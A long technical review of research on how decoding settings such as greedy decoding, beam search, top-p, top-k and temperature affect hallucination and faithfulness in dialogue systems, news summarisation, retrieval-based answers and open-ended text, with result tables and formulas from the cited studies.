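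Dziri and colleagues suggest that a model given the relevant facts often assigns the highest probability to the correct reply, so sampling a different reply risks an error. This is the case described earlier, in which sampling replaces a name the model would otherwise have got right. The training data probably contributed too. In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the human replies mention names that neither the conversation nor the nearby part of the graph supports. A model trained on such replies learns to add unsupported names. Sampling should add more of them than greedy decoding does, because it follows the learned probabilities more closely.

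In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) repeated the count on 200 replies per method, with the same kind of model and the same dataset. They found hallucinations in 21.1% of replies under greedy decoding, 20.6% under beam search, 31.6% under top-p at 0.9 and 36.9% under top-p at 0.5. The greedy and top-p 0.9 figures almost match the earlier ones, but the beam search figure is lower.

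Switching from greedy decoding to top-p sampling at 0.9 raised the share of replies containing an unsupported name similar to the expected one from 10.9% to 15.5%. The share containing a dissimilar unsupported name more than doubled, from 3.5% to 8.3%. Similar names were still the more common error, and readers are less likely to catch them.

In both studies, a threshold of 0.5 did not reduce hallucination compared with 0.9, even though it removes many more tokens. Neither study is large enough to show that 0.5 is worse. The pooled hallucination rates are 34.5% at 0.5 and 31.6% at 0.9, which makes a large benefit from the stricter threshold unlikely for this model and dataset. Experiments on other systems do show a benefit.

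### Fluent replies that drift from the source

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) studied systems that search Wikipedia before they reply. Their test conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of chats between two people, one of whom could consult Wikipedia passages. The dataset records the passage used for each human reply, so the researchers could compare a model's reply with both the human reply and the passage.

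They made both comparisons with F1, a measure of shared words:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the comparison text, and $R$ is the share of the comparison text's words that also occur in the reply. The comparison text is the human reply for ordinary F1 and the passage for Knowledge F1. The table gives both scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the BART-Large model with and without retrieval.

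| Decoding method | F1, no retrieval | Knowledge F1, no retrieval | F1, with retrieval | Knowledge F1, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20.9 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 26.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

In one dialogue system with retrieval, beam search and top-p sampling at 0.3 get nearly the same ordinary F1, but their knowledge F1 differs by 2.5 points. In a second retrieval system, the knowledge F1 gap was 4.3 points, and ordinary F1 was again almost the same.

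For example, when asked about the French footballer Thierry Henry, the model without retrieval called him a great player, but gave his year of birth as 1931 instead of 1977 and said he had played for England's youth teams. Much of that reply would suit any footballer, and human replies are full of the same conversational phrases. These shared phrases raise ordinary F1, and a wrong date hardly changes it. An encyclopedia passage consists largely of names, dates and places, so a reply that replaces them with invented ones shares fewer words with it, however natural it sounds.

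Knowledge F1 measures hallucination only indirectly. Shuster and colleagues had people judge 100 replies from each of nine systems, and found a correlation of −0.95 between knowledge F1 and the hallucination rate, against −0.55 for ordinary F1. One system had no retrieval and hallucinated in 68% of its replies, while the others ranged from 8% to 22%, so that one system could account for much of the correlation. The systems also differed in how they used retrieved text, not in how they decoded. A sampled reply can score lower on knowledge F1 because it is about something else, even if nothing in it is false.

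The researchers set a minimum length of 20 tokens for beam search, which may have left more room for material from the passage. This further weakens the comparison with top-p at 0.3. The larger drop, from 24.0 to 19.3 between the two top-p settings, doesn't have this problem. Under beam search, retrieval raised knowledge F1 by 8.9 points, and switching from beam search to top-p at 0.9 lowered it by 7.2. A developer who adds retrieval to make a chatbot more accurate could lose much of the benefit through the sampling settings.

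### Asking about objects that are not there

*Are Current Decoding Strategies Capable of Facing the Challenges of Visual Dialogue?* (Chaudhary, Tsani and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of the cut-off most clearly, because it tested many settings on one model. The test used GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player is secretly assigned an object in a photograph and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The model asked five questions per game. The researchers counted an object mentioned in a question as hallucinated if it was not in the photograph's list of labelled objects, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

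| Decoding method | Mentioned objects not in the image | Games with a repeated question | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.8% | 35.6% | 834 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 18.3% | 38.5% | 731 |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 18.0% | 32.4% | 1,016 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 19.1% | 25.7% | 1,192 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 23.8% | 12.4% | 1,912 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 22.8% | 14.9% | 1,462 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 25.1% | 10.4% | 1,879 |
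| Unrestricted sampling | 26.6% | 8.3% | 2,609 |

Top-p at 0.3 hallucinated about as often as greedy decoding while using a fifth more words. This is partly because it often makes the same choice as greedy decoding, since it keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.3. At p = 0.1, the model used 839 different words, only five more than with greedy decoding. Top-k keeps $k$ tokens however likely the top one is, and even with a $k$ of 5 it produced more hallucinated objects than top-p at 0.7 (21.1%).

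Here the results for p = 0.5 were much closer to those for greedy decoding than to those for p = 0.9, unlike in the two GPT-2 studies. The systems differ too much to say why. Chaudhary and colleagues used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and their model asked short questions, while GPT-2 made statements. Asking "Is it a vase?" about a photograph with no vase wastes a turn but doesn't assert anything false.

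Less randomness led to more repetition, and no setting avoided both repetition and hallucination. Confirm-it had the lowest hallucination rate, 15.1%. It runs a beam search, then picks the candidate question that would best confirm the model's current guess about the hidden object. It also identified the object most often, in 51% of games, compared with 47% for greedy decoding and 43% for unrestricted sampling. Generating several candidates and choosing between them by a separate criterion can therefore work better than adjusting the randomness alone.

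### Automatic scores disagree with one another

Paying people to check replies limits an experiment to a few models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used automatic scores instead and covered 37 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared greedy decoding, beam search, unrestricted sampling, top-k at 40 and top-p at 0.95. The models wrote replies for FaithDial, a version of Wizard of Wikipedia in which people had corrected the hallucinated replies, and answered the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

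Greedy decoding and beam search did better than sampling on most scores. Two scores on FaithDial that compare texts by similarity of meaning did not follow this pattern, and Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that repetitive output from weaker models is the cause. The main significance tests used nine scores on each dataset. The decoding method made a statistically significant difference, though not necessarily a large one, in every case except the factual consistency score from UniEval, a trained evaluation model, on TruthfulQA (p = 0.207).

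The bigger concern is that the scores may not measure hallucination reliably. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested some of them on replies that people had already labelled as hallucinated or not. The scores correlated weakly with one another, and on one group of datasets the UniEval score tended to fall when the score from a GPT-4 judge rose. On scales where guessing would score about 0.50 to 0.56, the GPT-4 judge averaged 0.74 and the UniEval score 0.50. A classifier called Critic scored 0.74 to 0.83 on dialogue like its training data but only 0.49 on dialogue from another source.

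Some scores looked better at detecting hallucination than they were. On one set of 2,950 replies, the UniEval score marked all but one as hallucinated. It was still right 83% of the time because 83% of the replies were hallucinated.

A poor score does not necessarily produce a false difference between decoding methods. Suppose that a method's true hallucination rate is $h$, and that an automatic judge flags a share $s$ of the hallucinated replies and a share $f$ of the good ones. The measured rate $m$ is then

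$$m=sh+f(1-h)$$

and the measured gap between methods A and B is

$$m_A-m_B=(s-f)(h_A-h_B)$$

With $s=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. If the judge is equally unreliable for every method, its errors shrink the measured gap but can't create one. A judge that favours one method's style can create a false gap. For instance, scores based on shared words favour replies that copy the source, so greedy decoding may score better only because it copies more.

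Dziri and colleagues and Das and colleagues had people judge the replies instead of using automatic scores, so their main finding, that GPT-2 hallucinates more when it samples, is the firmest of the older results. The knowledge F1 results deserve less confidence on their own, although Kulkarni and colleagues found the same pattern with that score. The agreement between such different measures supports the direction of the effect but doesn't reliably establish its size, which also depends on the model and the cut-off. Much newer systems still hallucinate often. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that even the best set-up in a difficult multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of its claims, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

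### Sampling five replies and keeping one

If only some sampled replies are wrong, a system can sample several and discard the doubtful ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, sampled five replies to each message and kept the one with the highest certainty. This doesn't change how each reply is generated, unlike methods that switch between the conversation and the supplied knowledge during decoding.

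They tried two definitions of certainty. The first is the average log-probability of the reply's $N$ tokens:

$$C(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Averaging rather than summing avoids the bias toward short texts of plain beam search. A single very unlikely token also lowers the average, so the ranking tends to reject replies that contain a token sampled from the tail.

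The second definition ignores the token probabilities and measures agreement in meaning. An entailment model estimates how strongly each reply supports each of the others, and the reply with the highest total wins:

$$A(s^{(i)})=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\text{Entailment}(s^{(i)},s^{(j)})$$

In one test, the supplied text stated that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis, Tennessee, at 13. Ordinary sampling gave his birthplace as Memphis, while ranking by agreement selected a reply that named Mississippi. If three of the five candidates name Mississippi and one names Memphis, the three matching replies raise one another's totals, and the Memphis reply gets a low total.

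Wan and colleagues trained four small models on FaithDial and used the Critic classifier to assess whether the replies were faithful. The table shows the share of replies classified as faithful for two of the models. The top-p runs also used a top-k limit of 50.

| Model and decoding method | Without ranking | Highest average log-probability | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, beam search | 66.0% | 73.9% | 71.6% |
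| GPT-2 small, top-k, k = 50 | 83.4% | 95.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2 small, top-p, p = 0.9 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| T5-base, beam search | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| T5-base, top-k, k = 50 | 78.8% | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| T5-base, top-p, p = 0.9 | 87.7% | 95.3% | 89.1% |

For GPT-2 small with top-k sampling, ranking candidate responses by probability cut the unfaithful share from 16.6% to 4.4%. Ranking them by agreement helped less with five candidates but improved with more, and with twenty, 94.5% of responses were faithful.

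The gains were smaller on conversations unlike the training data. On the TopicalChat dataset, ranking by probability raised the share of faithful replies only from 12.4% to 16.5% for GPT-2 small with top-k sampling, and lowered it from 26.4% to 23.8% for T5-base with top-p sampling. Ranking can't help when all five candidates are wrong, and it can do harm when the model gives a wrong candidate the highest probability. Certainty was also only weakly correlated with the estimated probability that an individual reply was hallucinated, with correlations from −0.27 to −0.17 for the log-probability measure and from −0.17 to −0.07 for agreement.

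In the unranked results, sampling did not always increase hallucination. On FaithDial, beam search was much less faithful than sampling for GPT-2 small and the two models not shown in the table, while the opposite was true for T5-base. Wan and colleagues don't explain why beam search did worse for those three models. The cause may be their beam search code, which they wrote themselves, or repetitive output, which Kulkarni and colleagues suspected on the same dataset.

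They did not test greedy decoding, which matters for anyone deciding whether to use the method. Choosing the most probable of five samples moves the output back towards the text that greedy decoding and beam search look for, and takes about five times as much compute as generating one reply. For T5-base on FaithDial, plain beam search was more faithful than any of the ranked samples. The method is most useful when a developer wants some variety and would sample anyway. Even then, the selected replies may be blander, which the experiments would not have shown because they measured only faithfulness.

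## Does sampling make summaries and source-based answers less faithful?

A model that summarises an article has the facts in front of it and little need for variety, so sampling offers it less than it offers a chatbot. In older summarisation models it also did clear harm. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, found that top-p sampling produced less faithful news summaries than greedy decoding, and that beam search usually produced the most faithful ones. (The lead author, David Wan, is not the Wan who ranked sampled dialogue replies.)

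### Greedy, sampled and beam-searched news summaries

The main tests used versions of BART-large, a 406-million-parameter model, trained on two collections of news articles. CNN/DM pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with their story highlights, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

One of the four automatic scores, DAE, checks whether the article supports the grammatical links between the words of a sentence, such as who did what. It counts a sentence as wrong if at least one link is unsupported. Human judges also rated 200 summaries per method from each collection, with three judges per summary and the majority deciding. The table gives the DAE error rate, the FactCC score (higher is better) and the share of summaries in which the judges found no error.

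| Decoding method | CNN/DM: DAE error | CNN/DM: FactCC | CNN/DM: no error | XSum: DAE error | XSum: FactCC | XSum: no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.15% | 69.61 | 92.5% | 65.35% | 23.53 | 45.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 21.61% | 54.05 | 81.5% | 76.20% | 21.04 | 32.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 3.30% | 84.23 | 98.0% | 63.49% | 22.97 | 43.5% |

The judges found errors in a larger share of the sampled summaries than of the greedy ones. The difference was 11 to 13 percentage points, too large to attribute to chance. The 1.5-point difference between greedy decoding and beam search on XSum could easily be due to chance. These ratings measure whether a summary is faithful to its article, not whether it is true. For example, the judges' instructions counted it as a major error if a summary gave the hour a fire broke out and the article didn't.

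Greedy decoding scores higher than beam search on only one automatic measure, FactCC on XSum, and the difference is half a point. FactCC is a weak guide on XSum, where its rank correlation with human judgements of the summaries is 0.19, compared with 0.33 for DAE.

Wan and colleagues also varied the threshold $p$ and the beam width, and repeated the tests with PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model built for summarisation. These are the DAE error rates:

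| Decoding method | BART, CNN/DM | PEGASUS, CNN/DM | PEGASUS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 3.30% | 8.23% | 66.48% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 5.80% | 11.40% | 67.72% |
| Greedy | 8.15% | 15.44% | 68.33% |
| Top-p, p = 0.3 | 8.40% | 15.72% | 69.23% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 10.05% | 17.25% | 70.07% |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 12.64% | 20.97% | 72.72% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 21.61% | 28.53% | 76.23% |

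Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.3 performs almost as well as greedy decoding, as in the picture-guessing game. For BART, most of the loss in faithfulness occurs between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9.

The table omits BART on XSum because those results look faulty. At $p=0.1$, top-p nearly always makes the same choice as greedy decoding, so the error rate should be close to the greedy 65.35%. Instead it was 76.07%, and it stayed between 75% and 77% at every value of $p$. The setting probably had no effect in those runs. If so, the 76.20% in the first table is a reasonable figure for some form of sampling, but not necessarily for $p=0.9$, and the same applies to the human ratings of sampled XSum summaries. The PEGASUS results are a better guide because the error rate rises steadily with $p$, as expected.

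### Why decoding helps so much less on XSum

Switching PEGASUS from top-p sampling at 0.9 to beam search removed 71% of the DAE errors on CNN/DM but only 13% on XSum. The difference is probably due mainly to the training data. The XSum reference summaries are the journalists' own introductions, and Maynez and colleagues found that most of them contain details missing from the article. As with the dialogue data, a model trained on them learns to add such details.

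Decoding can't easily correct a model that has learned from its training data to add unsupported details. Suppose an article gives only a politician's surname, and in 70% of similar training examples the reference adds a first name. A model that has learned this frequency assigns a probability of 0.70 to adding one, so sampling adds an unsupported first name 70% of the time and greedy decoding does so every time. If only 10% of the references had added a first name, sampling would do so 10% of the time and greedy decoding never would. Choosing the most probable token therefore reduces unsupported additions that are rare in the training data but makes common ones more frequent.

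Noisy references may be only part of the explanation, because a one-sentence summary of a long article also requires heavy rewording. A model can write CNN/DM highlights largely by copying, which is less likely to introduce errors.

### Ranking finished summaries

Widening the beam only slightly improved the faithfulness of the summary that beam search returned, but it greatly improved the faithfulness of the most faithful candidate. The candidates often included a more faithful summary that was ranked too low to be returned. Wan and colleagues therefore scored all ten candidates for faithfulness and chose the one with the highest score.

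They combined four automatic scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C=0.29\,\text{FactCC}-0.29\,\text{DAE}+1.97\,\text{BS-Fact}+0.94\,\text{QuestEval}-1.91$$

BS-Fact measures how close in meaning the summary's words are to words in the article, and QuestEval compares answers to questions about the two texts. The weights come from a linear regression on human judgements of faithfulness. DAE has a negative weight because it is an error rate.

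Ranking cut the DAE error from 63.49% to 51.48% on XSum and from 3.30% to 1.92% on CNN/DM. The share of summaries that human raters judged error-free rose less, from 43.5% to 49.5% on XSum and from 98.0% to 98.5% on CNN/DM. With 200 summaries, even the gain on XSum could be due to chance.

The gains on automatic metrics are partly circular, because Wan and colleagues used the same four scores to choose the summaries and to grade them. When they ranked the XSum candidates by FactCC alone, the FactCC score nearly doubled, from 22.97 to 41.93, but the DAE error barely changed, from 63.49% to 63.47%. There was no sign in DAE that the chosen summaries contained fewer errors. A summary is less likely to do well by accident on a composite of the four scores, and the composite agreed better with human judgements than any single score did. Still, choosing summaries by the composite is almost certain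 to raise the four scores themselves. The results on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles that was not used to set the composite's weights, have the same weakness. DAE error fell from 60% to 47%, but no people rated those summaries.

### Looking ahead before choosing a token

Ranking can only choose among summaries that beam search happened to produce. The second remedy, lookahead, intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing. For each candidate token, the program lets the model finish the summary, scores the finished text for faithfulness, and adds that score to the usual one:

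$$f(y_t)=\log P(y_{1:t}\mid x)+w\cdot\max_{L}h(y_{1:t+l},x)$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y_{1:t}$ is the summary up to and including the candidate token, and $l$ is the number of further tokens needed to complete it. $L$ is the set of completions the program tries, $h$ is the faithfulness score, and $w$ is the weight given to that score. Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact for $h$ and completed each summary greedily, so $L$ contained one completion per candidate. They tuned $w$ to 25 for CNN/DM and 55 for XSum.

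Suppose that "World" has a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "British" has 0.3, and that the finished summaries score 0.88 and 0.91 for faithfulness. With $w=55$, the totals are $-0.51+48.40=47.89$ for "World" and $-1.20+50.05=48.85$ for "British", so the less probable word wins. Had the faithfulness scores differed by only 0.01, "World" would have kept its lead. (The two words come from an illustration by Wan and colleagues; the numbers are invented.)

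Scoring the unfinished summary instead gave hardly any benefit, partly because the available faithfulness scores are designed for complete texts. A token such as "World" is also harmless by itself, but it leads to an unfaithful sentence.

| Method | CNN/DM: DAE error | XSum: DAE error | XSum: FactCC | XSum: no error (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.30% | 63.49% | 22.97 | 43.5% |
| With ranking | 1.92% | 51.48% | 40.11 | 49.5% |
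| With lookahead | 1.68% | 50.04% | 23.38 | 56.5% |
| With both | 1.08% | 41.04% | 38.86 | not rated |

Lookahead is the better supported of the two remedies. It optimises BS-Fact but also lowered DAE error, which it doesn't optimise, and its 13-point gain in the human ratings is unlikely to be chance. A developer who relied on FactCC alone would have chosen ranking, which the judges rated lower.

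More faithful summaries also tended to copy more from the article. On the XSum examples that people rated, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 30% in relative terms and lowered a measure of rewording by 7%, so copying probably accounts for only some of the gain. Judges also picked the lookahead summaries as the most informative on both collections, but agreed only weakly with one another on this.

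Lookahead takes much more computing time than ordinary beam search. Even when limited to the five most probable tokens at each step, it took 33 hours to summarise the XSum test set on one graphics processor and about 70 hours to summarise CNN/DM. Ordinary beam search took about four hours.

Wan and colleagues recovered most of the speed by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of a slower system, the teacher. The student learned from the original references $y$ and from the teacher's more faithful summaries $y_{\text{gen}}$ together:

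$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(y',y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(y',y_{\text{gen}})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $y'$ is the student's output, and $\lambda=1$ gives both targets equal weight. On XSum, the lookahead system's student took 0.49 seconds per summary with greedy decoding, compared with 3.00 seconds for its teacher. The student's DAE error was 58.02%, compared with 52.50% for the teacher and 65.35% for the original model with greedy decoding.

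This remedy reduces the influence of the noisy references directly, since half of the training signal no longer comes from them. Over five rounds, with each student teaching the next and the teachers choosing summaries by BS-Fact, the DAE error fell to 45.85%. Overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) also fell, from 36.59 in the first round to 33.60 in the fifth. That could mean the summaries got worse, or just that they contained fewer of the journalists' unsupported details, and nobody rated the students' summaries by hand to find out.

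### Long answers from retrieved passages

Answering questions from retrieved documents is a similar task, except that the model may also draw on what it learned in training. In *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, Stolfo (2024) counted a sentence as grounded if an entailment model found support for it in one of the retrieved passages or in one of the five closest passages from the model's training data. This method requires a model whose training data are public. The decoding comparison used one such model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia.

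The questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers. For "What bodies of water surround Cabo San Lucas?" the accepted answers are the Pacific Ocean, the Gulf of California and the Sea of Cortez, and a response that contains two of these names scores 2/3. A response can score well and still be mostly wrong. Pythia's response, for example, included the right names but also the false statement that the Gulf of California connects the Pacific to the Atlantic. Across the whole set, nearly half of the sentences in responses with at least one correct answer had no support.

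Stolfo therefore combined the two measures. If response $i$ has a correctness score $c_i$ and a share $g_i$ of grounded sentences, the average score at a threshold $x$ is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\cdot\mathbf{1}[g_i\ge x]$$

so a response with too few grounded sentences scores zero. With no groundedness requirement, top-p sampling could score higher than beam search. As the threshold rose, the scores for sampling dropped quickly, and greedy decoding declined too, while those for beam search hardly changed, especially with wider beams. Many of the correct answers from sampling came surrounded by invented material.

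Part of this advantage comes from shorter answers. If each sentence had an independent 80% chance of being grounded, 64% of two-sentence responses would be fully grounded, but only 33% of five-sentence responses would be. Responses from wider beams were generally shorter and copied longer stretches of the retrieved passages word for word. Copied sentences are grounded almost by definition, but they may not answer the question, which may be an acceptable trade-off for a medical or legal assistant. The decline under greedy decoding suggests that removing randomness is not enough to keep responses grounded.

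### Summaries by current models

BART, PEGASUS and Pythia are small, old models, and chatbots now rarely use beam search. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the temperature or top-p of current models and check whether the summaries are faithful. Contrastive and constrained decoding are other ways to steer a model towards its source.

Several studies measure overlap with reference summaries, using ROUGE, rather than faithfulness. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven decoding methods on 100 biomedical articles. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beam search had the highest ROUGE score (0.237) and top-k the lowest (0.216), but the differences between methods on summarisation were not statistically significant. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) tested temperatures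 of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and found the best ROUGE scores at 0.1. Both results fit the older pattern, but the XSum references show that ROUGE can have little to do with faithfulness.

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) measured how close summaries were in meaning to the source article. On CNN/DM, top-k at 50, top-p at 0.9 and min-p all scored between 0.16 and 0.18, while a temperature of 1.5 with no cut-off scored −0.24. Using a cut-off mattered far more than which one was used, at least at that temperature.

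The strongest recent evidence that temperature matters is Peters and Chin-Yee's (2025) *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They looked for conclusions broader than the evidence reported, such as "parental warmth is protective" in place of a finding about the particular people studied. Summaries written at temperature zero had 76% lower odds of containing a broad conclusion than those written at 0.7. If 60% of summaries at 0.7 contained one, about 26% would at zero. The standard error is consistent with a reduction in the odds of between 50% and 88%.

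Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature only for models they accessed through an API, so the result doesn't cover ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek or the newer Claude models in their study. They also counted a change from past to present tense as a broader conclusion, so a summary can fail their test without containing an invented fact.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. People compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 120 documents, including novels, scientific papers and European laws. On faithfulness, the human summaries won 68% of the comparisons at temperature zero, and 69% at both 0.3 and 0.7 with top-p at 0.95. Changing the prompt made more difference, as the human win rate rose to 74% with a bare one-sentence instruction and fell to 64% when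 the models checked and revised their own drafts.

For these models, moderate sampling had no visible effect on how faithful people found the summaries. But the test was small, and a win rate against human writers could miss an extra error in one of every twenty summaries. Liu and colleagues also tested no temperature above 0.7, while many services run at 1. If any of the commercial models ignored the temperature setting, as some newer ones do, the comparison would understate the effect of temperature.

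The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee tested older models and had trained coders look for one subtle kind of overstatement, which a general faithfulness rating might miss. For document question answering, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also found that temperature mostly had modest effects, and that zero was not always the best setting. Developers summarising scientific papers have some reason to choose a low temperature where the model allows it, but judging by Liu and colleagues' results, a better prompt and a second pass over the draft would probably help more.

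## What happens to facts when a model writes from memory?

When a model continues a text without a source, every fact comes from what it learned in training. Two older studies found that in this setting, sampling produces more false or unsupported statements than greedy decoding, while greedy decoding and beam search repeat themselves far more. The researchers described this as a trade-off between accuracy and variety, but part of it disappears if a repeated true sentence counts only once.

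### Continuing Wikipedia's opening sentences

In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave a model the title and first sentence of each of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. The model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and had trained on 16 billion words of news, wrote 256 tokens per page. An automatic fact checker then compared the first five sentences of each text with Wikipedia and labelled each sentence supported, refuted or impossible to verify.

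Suppose Wikipedia supports two of the five sentences, refutes one and doesn't settle the other two. Then 40% of all five sentences are supported, or 67% of the three verified ones. If the two supported sentences state the same fact, only one sentence in five is both new and supported.

The researchers also tried four modified forms of beam search, and the table includes the two that worked best. One prevents any 20-token sequence from repeating. The other, delayed beam search, samples the first token of each sentence and completes the sentence with beam search.

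| Method | Supported, of verified sentences | Supported, of all sentences | New and supported, of all sentences | Different four-token sequences per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 144 |
| Top-p, p = 0.4 | 70.8% | 13.9% | 11.4% | 137 |
| Greedy | 78.7% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 67 |
| Beam search, width 15 | 84.5% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 60 |
| Beam search with blocking | 83.4% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 92 |
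| Delayed beam search | 79.0% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 112 |
| Wikipedia itself | 93.0% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 222 |

Beam search produced almost twice as many supported sentences as top-p, but hardly any more that were new. In one example, it repeated the prompt about Princess Margaret's parents over and over. The prompt came from Wikipedia, so every copy counted as supported.

The near-equality in new supported sentences also depends on the settings. Massarelli and colleagues tuned each method to maximise this score, and so chose very mild sampling. With $p=0.4$, top-p often makes the same choice as greedy decoding. Raising $k$ or $p$ made the text less accurate, so the result doesn't show that sampling at a more typical $p=0.9$ would produce as many true statements.

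The fact checker was also weak, finding support for only 37% of the sentences in Wikipedia's own articles. It identified 46% of the sentences that people judged to be supported and only 6% of those they judged to be refuted, so the percentages in the first column are much too high.

### New facts, false claims and repeats

People also checked the text for 200 of the prompts. The last column of the next table is an estimate from the published averages. With top-k, for example, new supported sentences made up 20.1% of all sentences and 41.2% of the new verified ones. That implies that about 49 in every 100 sentences were new and verified, and that about 29 of those 49 were false.

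| Method | Supported, of verified sentences | Repeats, per 100 sentences | New and true, per 100 | New and false, per 100 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 41.4% | 16.0 | 20.1 | 29 |
| Greedy | 42.2% | 35.6 | 17.6 | 25 |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 38.7 | 20.1 | 11 |
| Beam search with blocking | 56.9% | 31.6 | 19.7 | 14 |
| Delayed beam search | 50.2% | 25.0 | 23.3 | 23 |

Greedy decoding was barely more accurate than top-k here, and only beam search kept a large advantage. Beam search and top-k produced the same number of new true statements, but top-k produced more than twice as many new false ones. A plausible explanation is that the model soon runs out of facts it has learned well. Beam search then repeats an earlier sentence, while sampling moves on to new claims that are mostly wrong.

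So repetition doesn't make a model more factual, but it takes up space that false claims might otherwise fill. Plain beam search helps a lot if a user wants to avoid false statements, but does little to increase the number of true ones.

Blocking repeated sequences produced the most new true statements in the automatic results, but that lead vanished when people checked the text. The model often repeated a sentence anyway, with a word or two changed. It wrote that the gangster Whitey Bulger was a fugitive "until" his capture, then repeated the sentence with "before". In another case, blocking an exact repeat turned a true sentence into a false one. The original correctly called Princess Margaret the younger daughter of George VI, but the versions written under blocking called her the "eldest daughter" and "oldest child", although Elizabeth II was older.

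Delayed beam search produced the most new true statements in the human ratings, though with only 200 prompts, its lead of about three points could be due to chance. The model still made up facts with this method. In one example, it sampled the first word, "After", and beam search chose the rest of a sentence saying that Princess Margaret divorced Antony Armstrong-Jones in 1978 and married Peter Townsend in June of that year. The divorce is real, but she never married Townsend.

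All these prompts were about very popular subjects. Massarelli and colleagues also tried random Wikipedia pages and found fewer supported sentences, as one would expect for subjects that appear less often in training data.

### Larger models made fewer errors, but the gap remained

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with top-p at the more usual threshold of 0.9. It tested five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The prompts were 8,000 true statements, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath", and 8,000 false ones.

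Their main measure was named-entity error. A program found the names, places, dates and similar items in each continuation, and counted an item as an error if it didn't appear in the Wikipedia article on the prompt's subject. These are the results for the true prompts:

| Model size | Entity error, greedy | Entity error, top-p 0.9 | Texts ending in repetition, greedy | Texts ending in repetition, top-p 0.9 |
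|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 45.2% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 19.4% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Larger models had lower error rates under both methods, but the gap between the methods only narrowed from 15 percentage points to 12.5. In relative terms the gap grew, since sampling raised the error rate by 31% in the smallest model and by 60% in the largest. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding had a lower error rate than the 530-billion-parameter model with sampling.

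This pattern makes sense if a larger model more often gives the correct name the highest probability, because then only sampling can produce a wrong one. But part of the gap probably comes from how the measure counts errors. After the prompt "Michael Jordan was in 'The Dream Team'", the sampled text began "Mickey Mouse is Disney" and went on to other famous names. The measure would probably count "Mickey Mouse" as an error because it has nothing to do with Jordan, even though the text makes no false claim about anyone.

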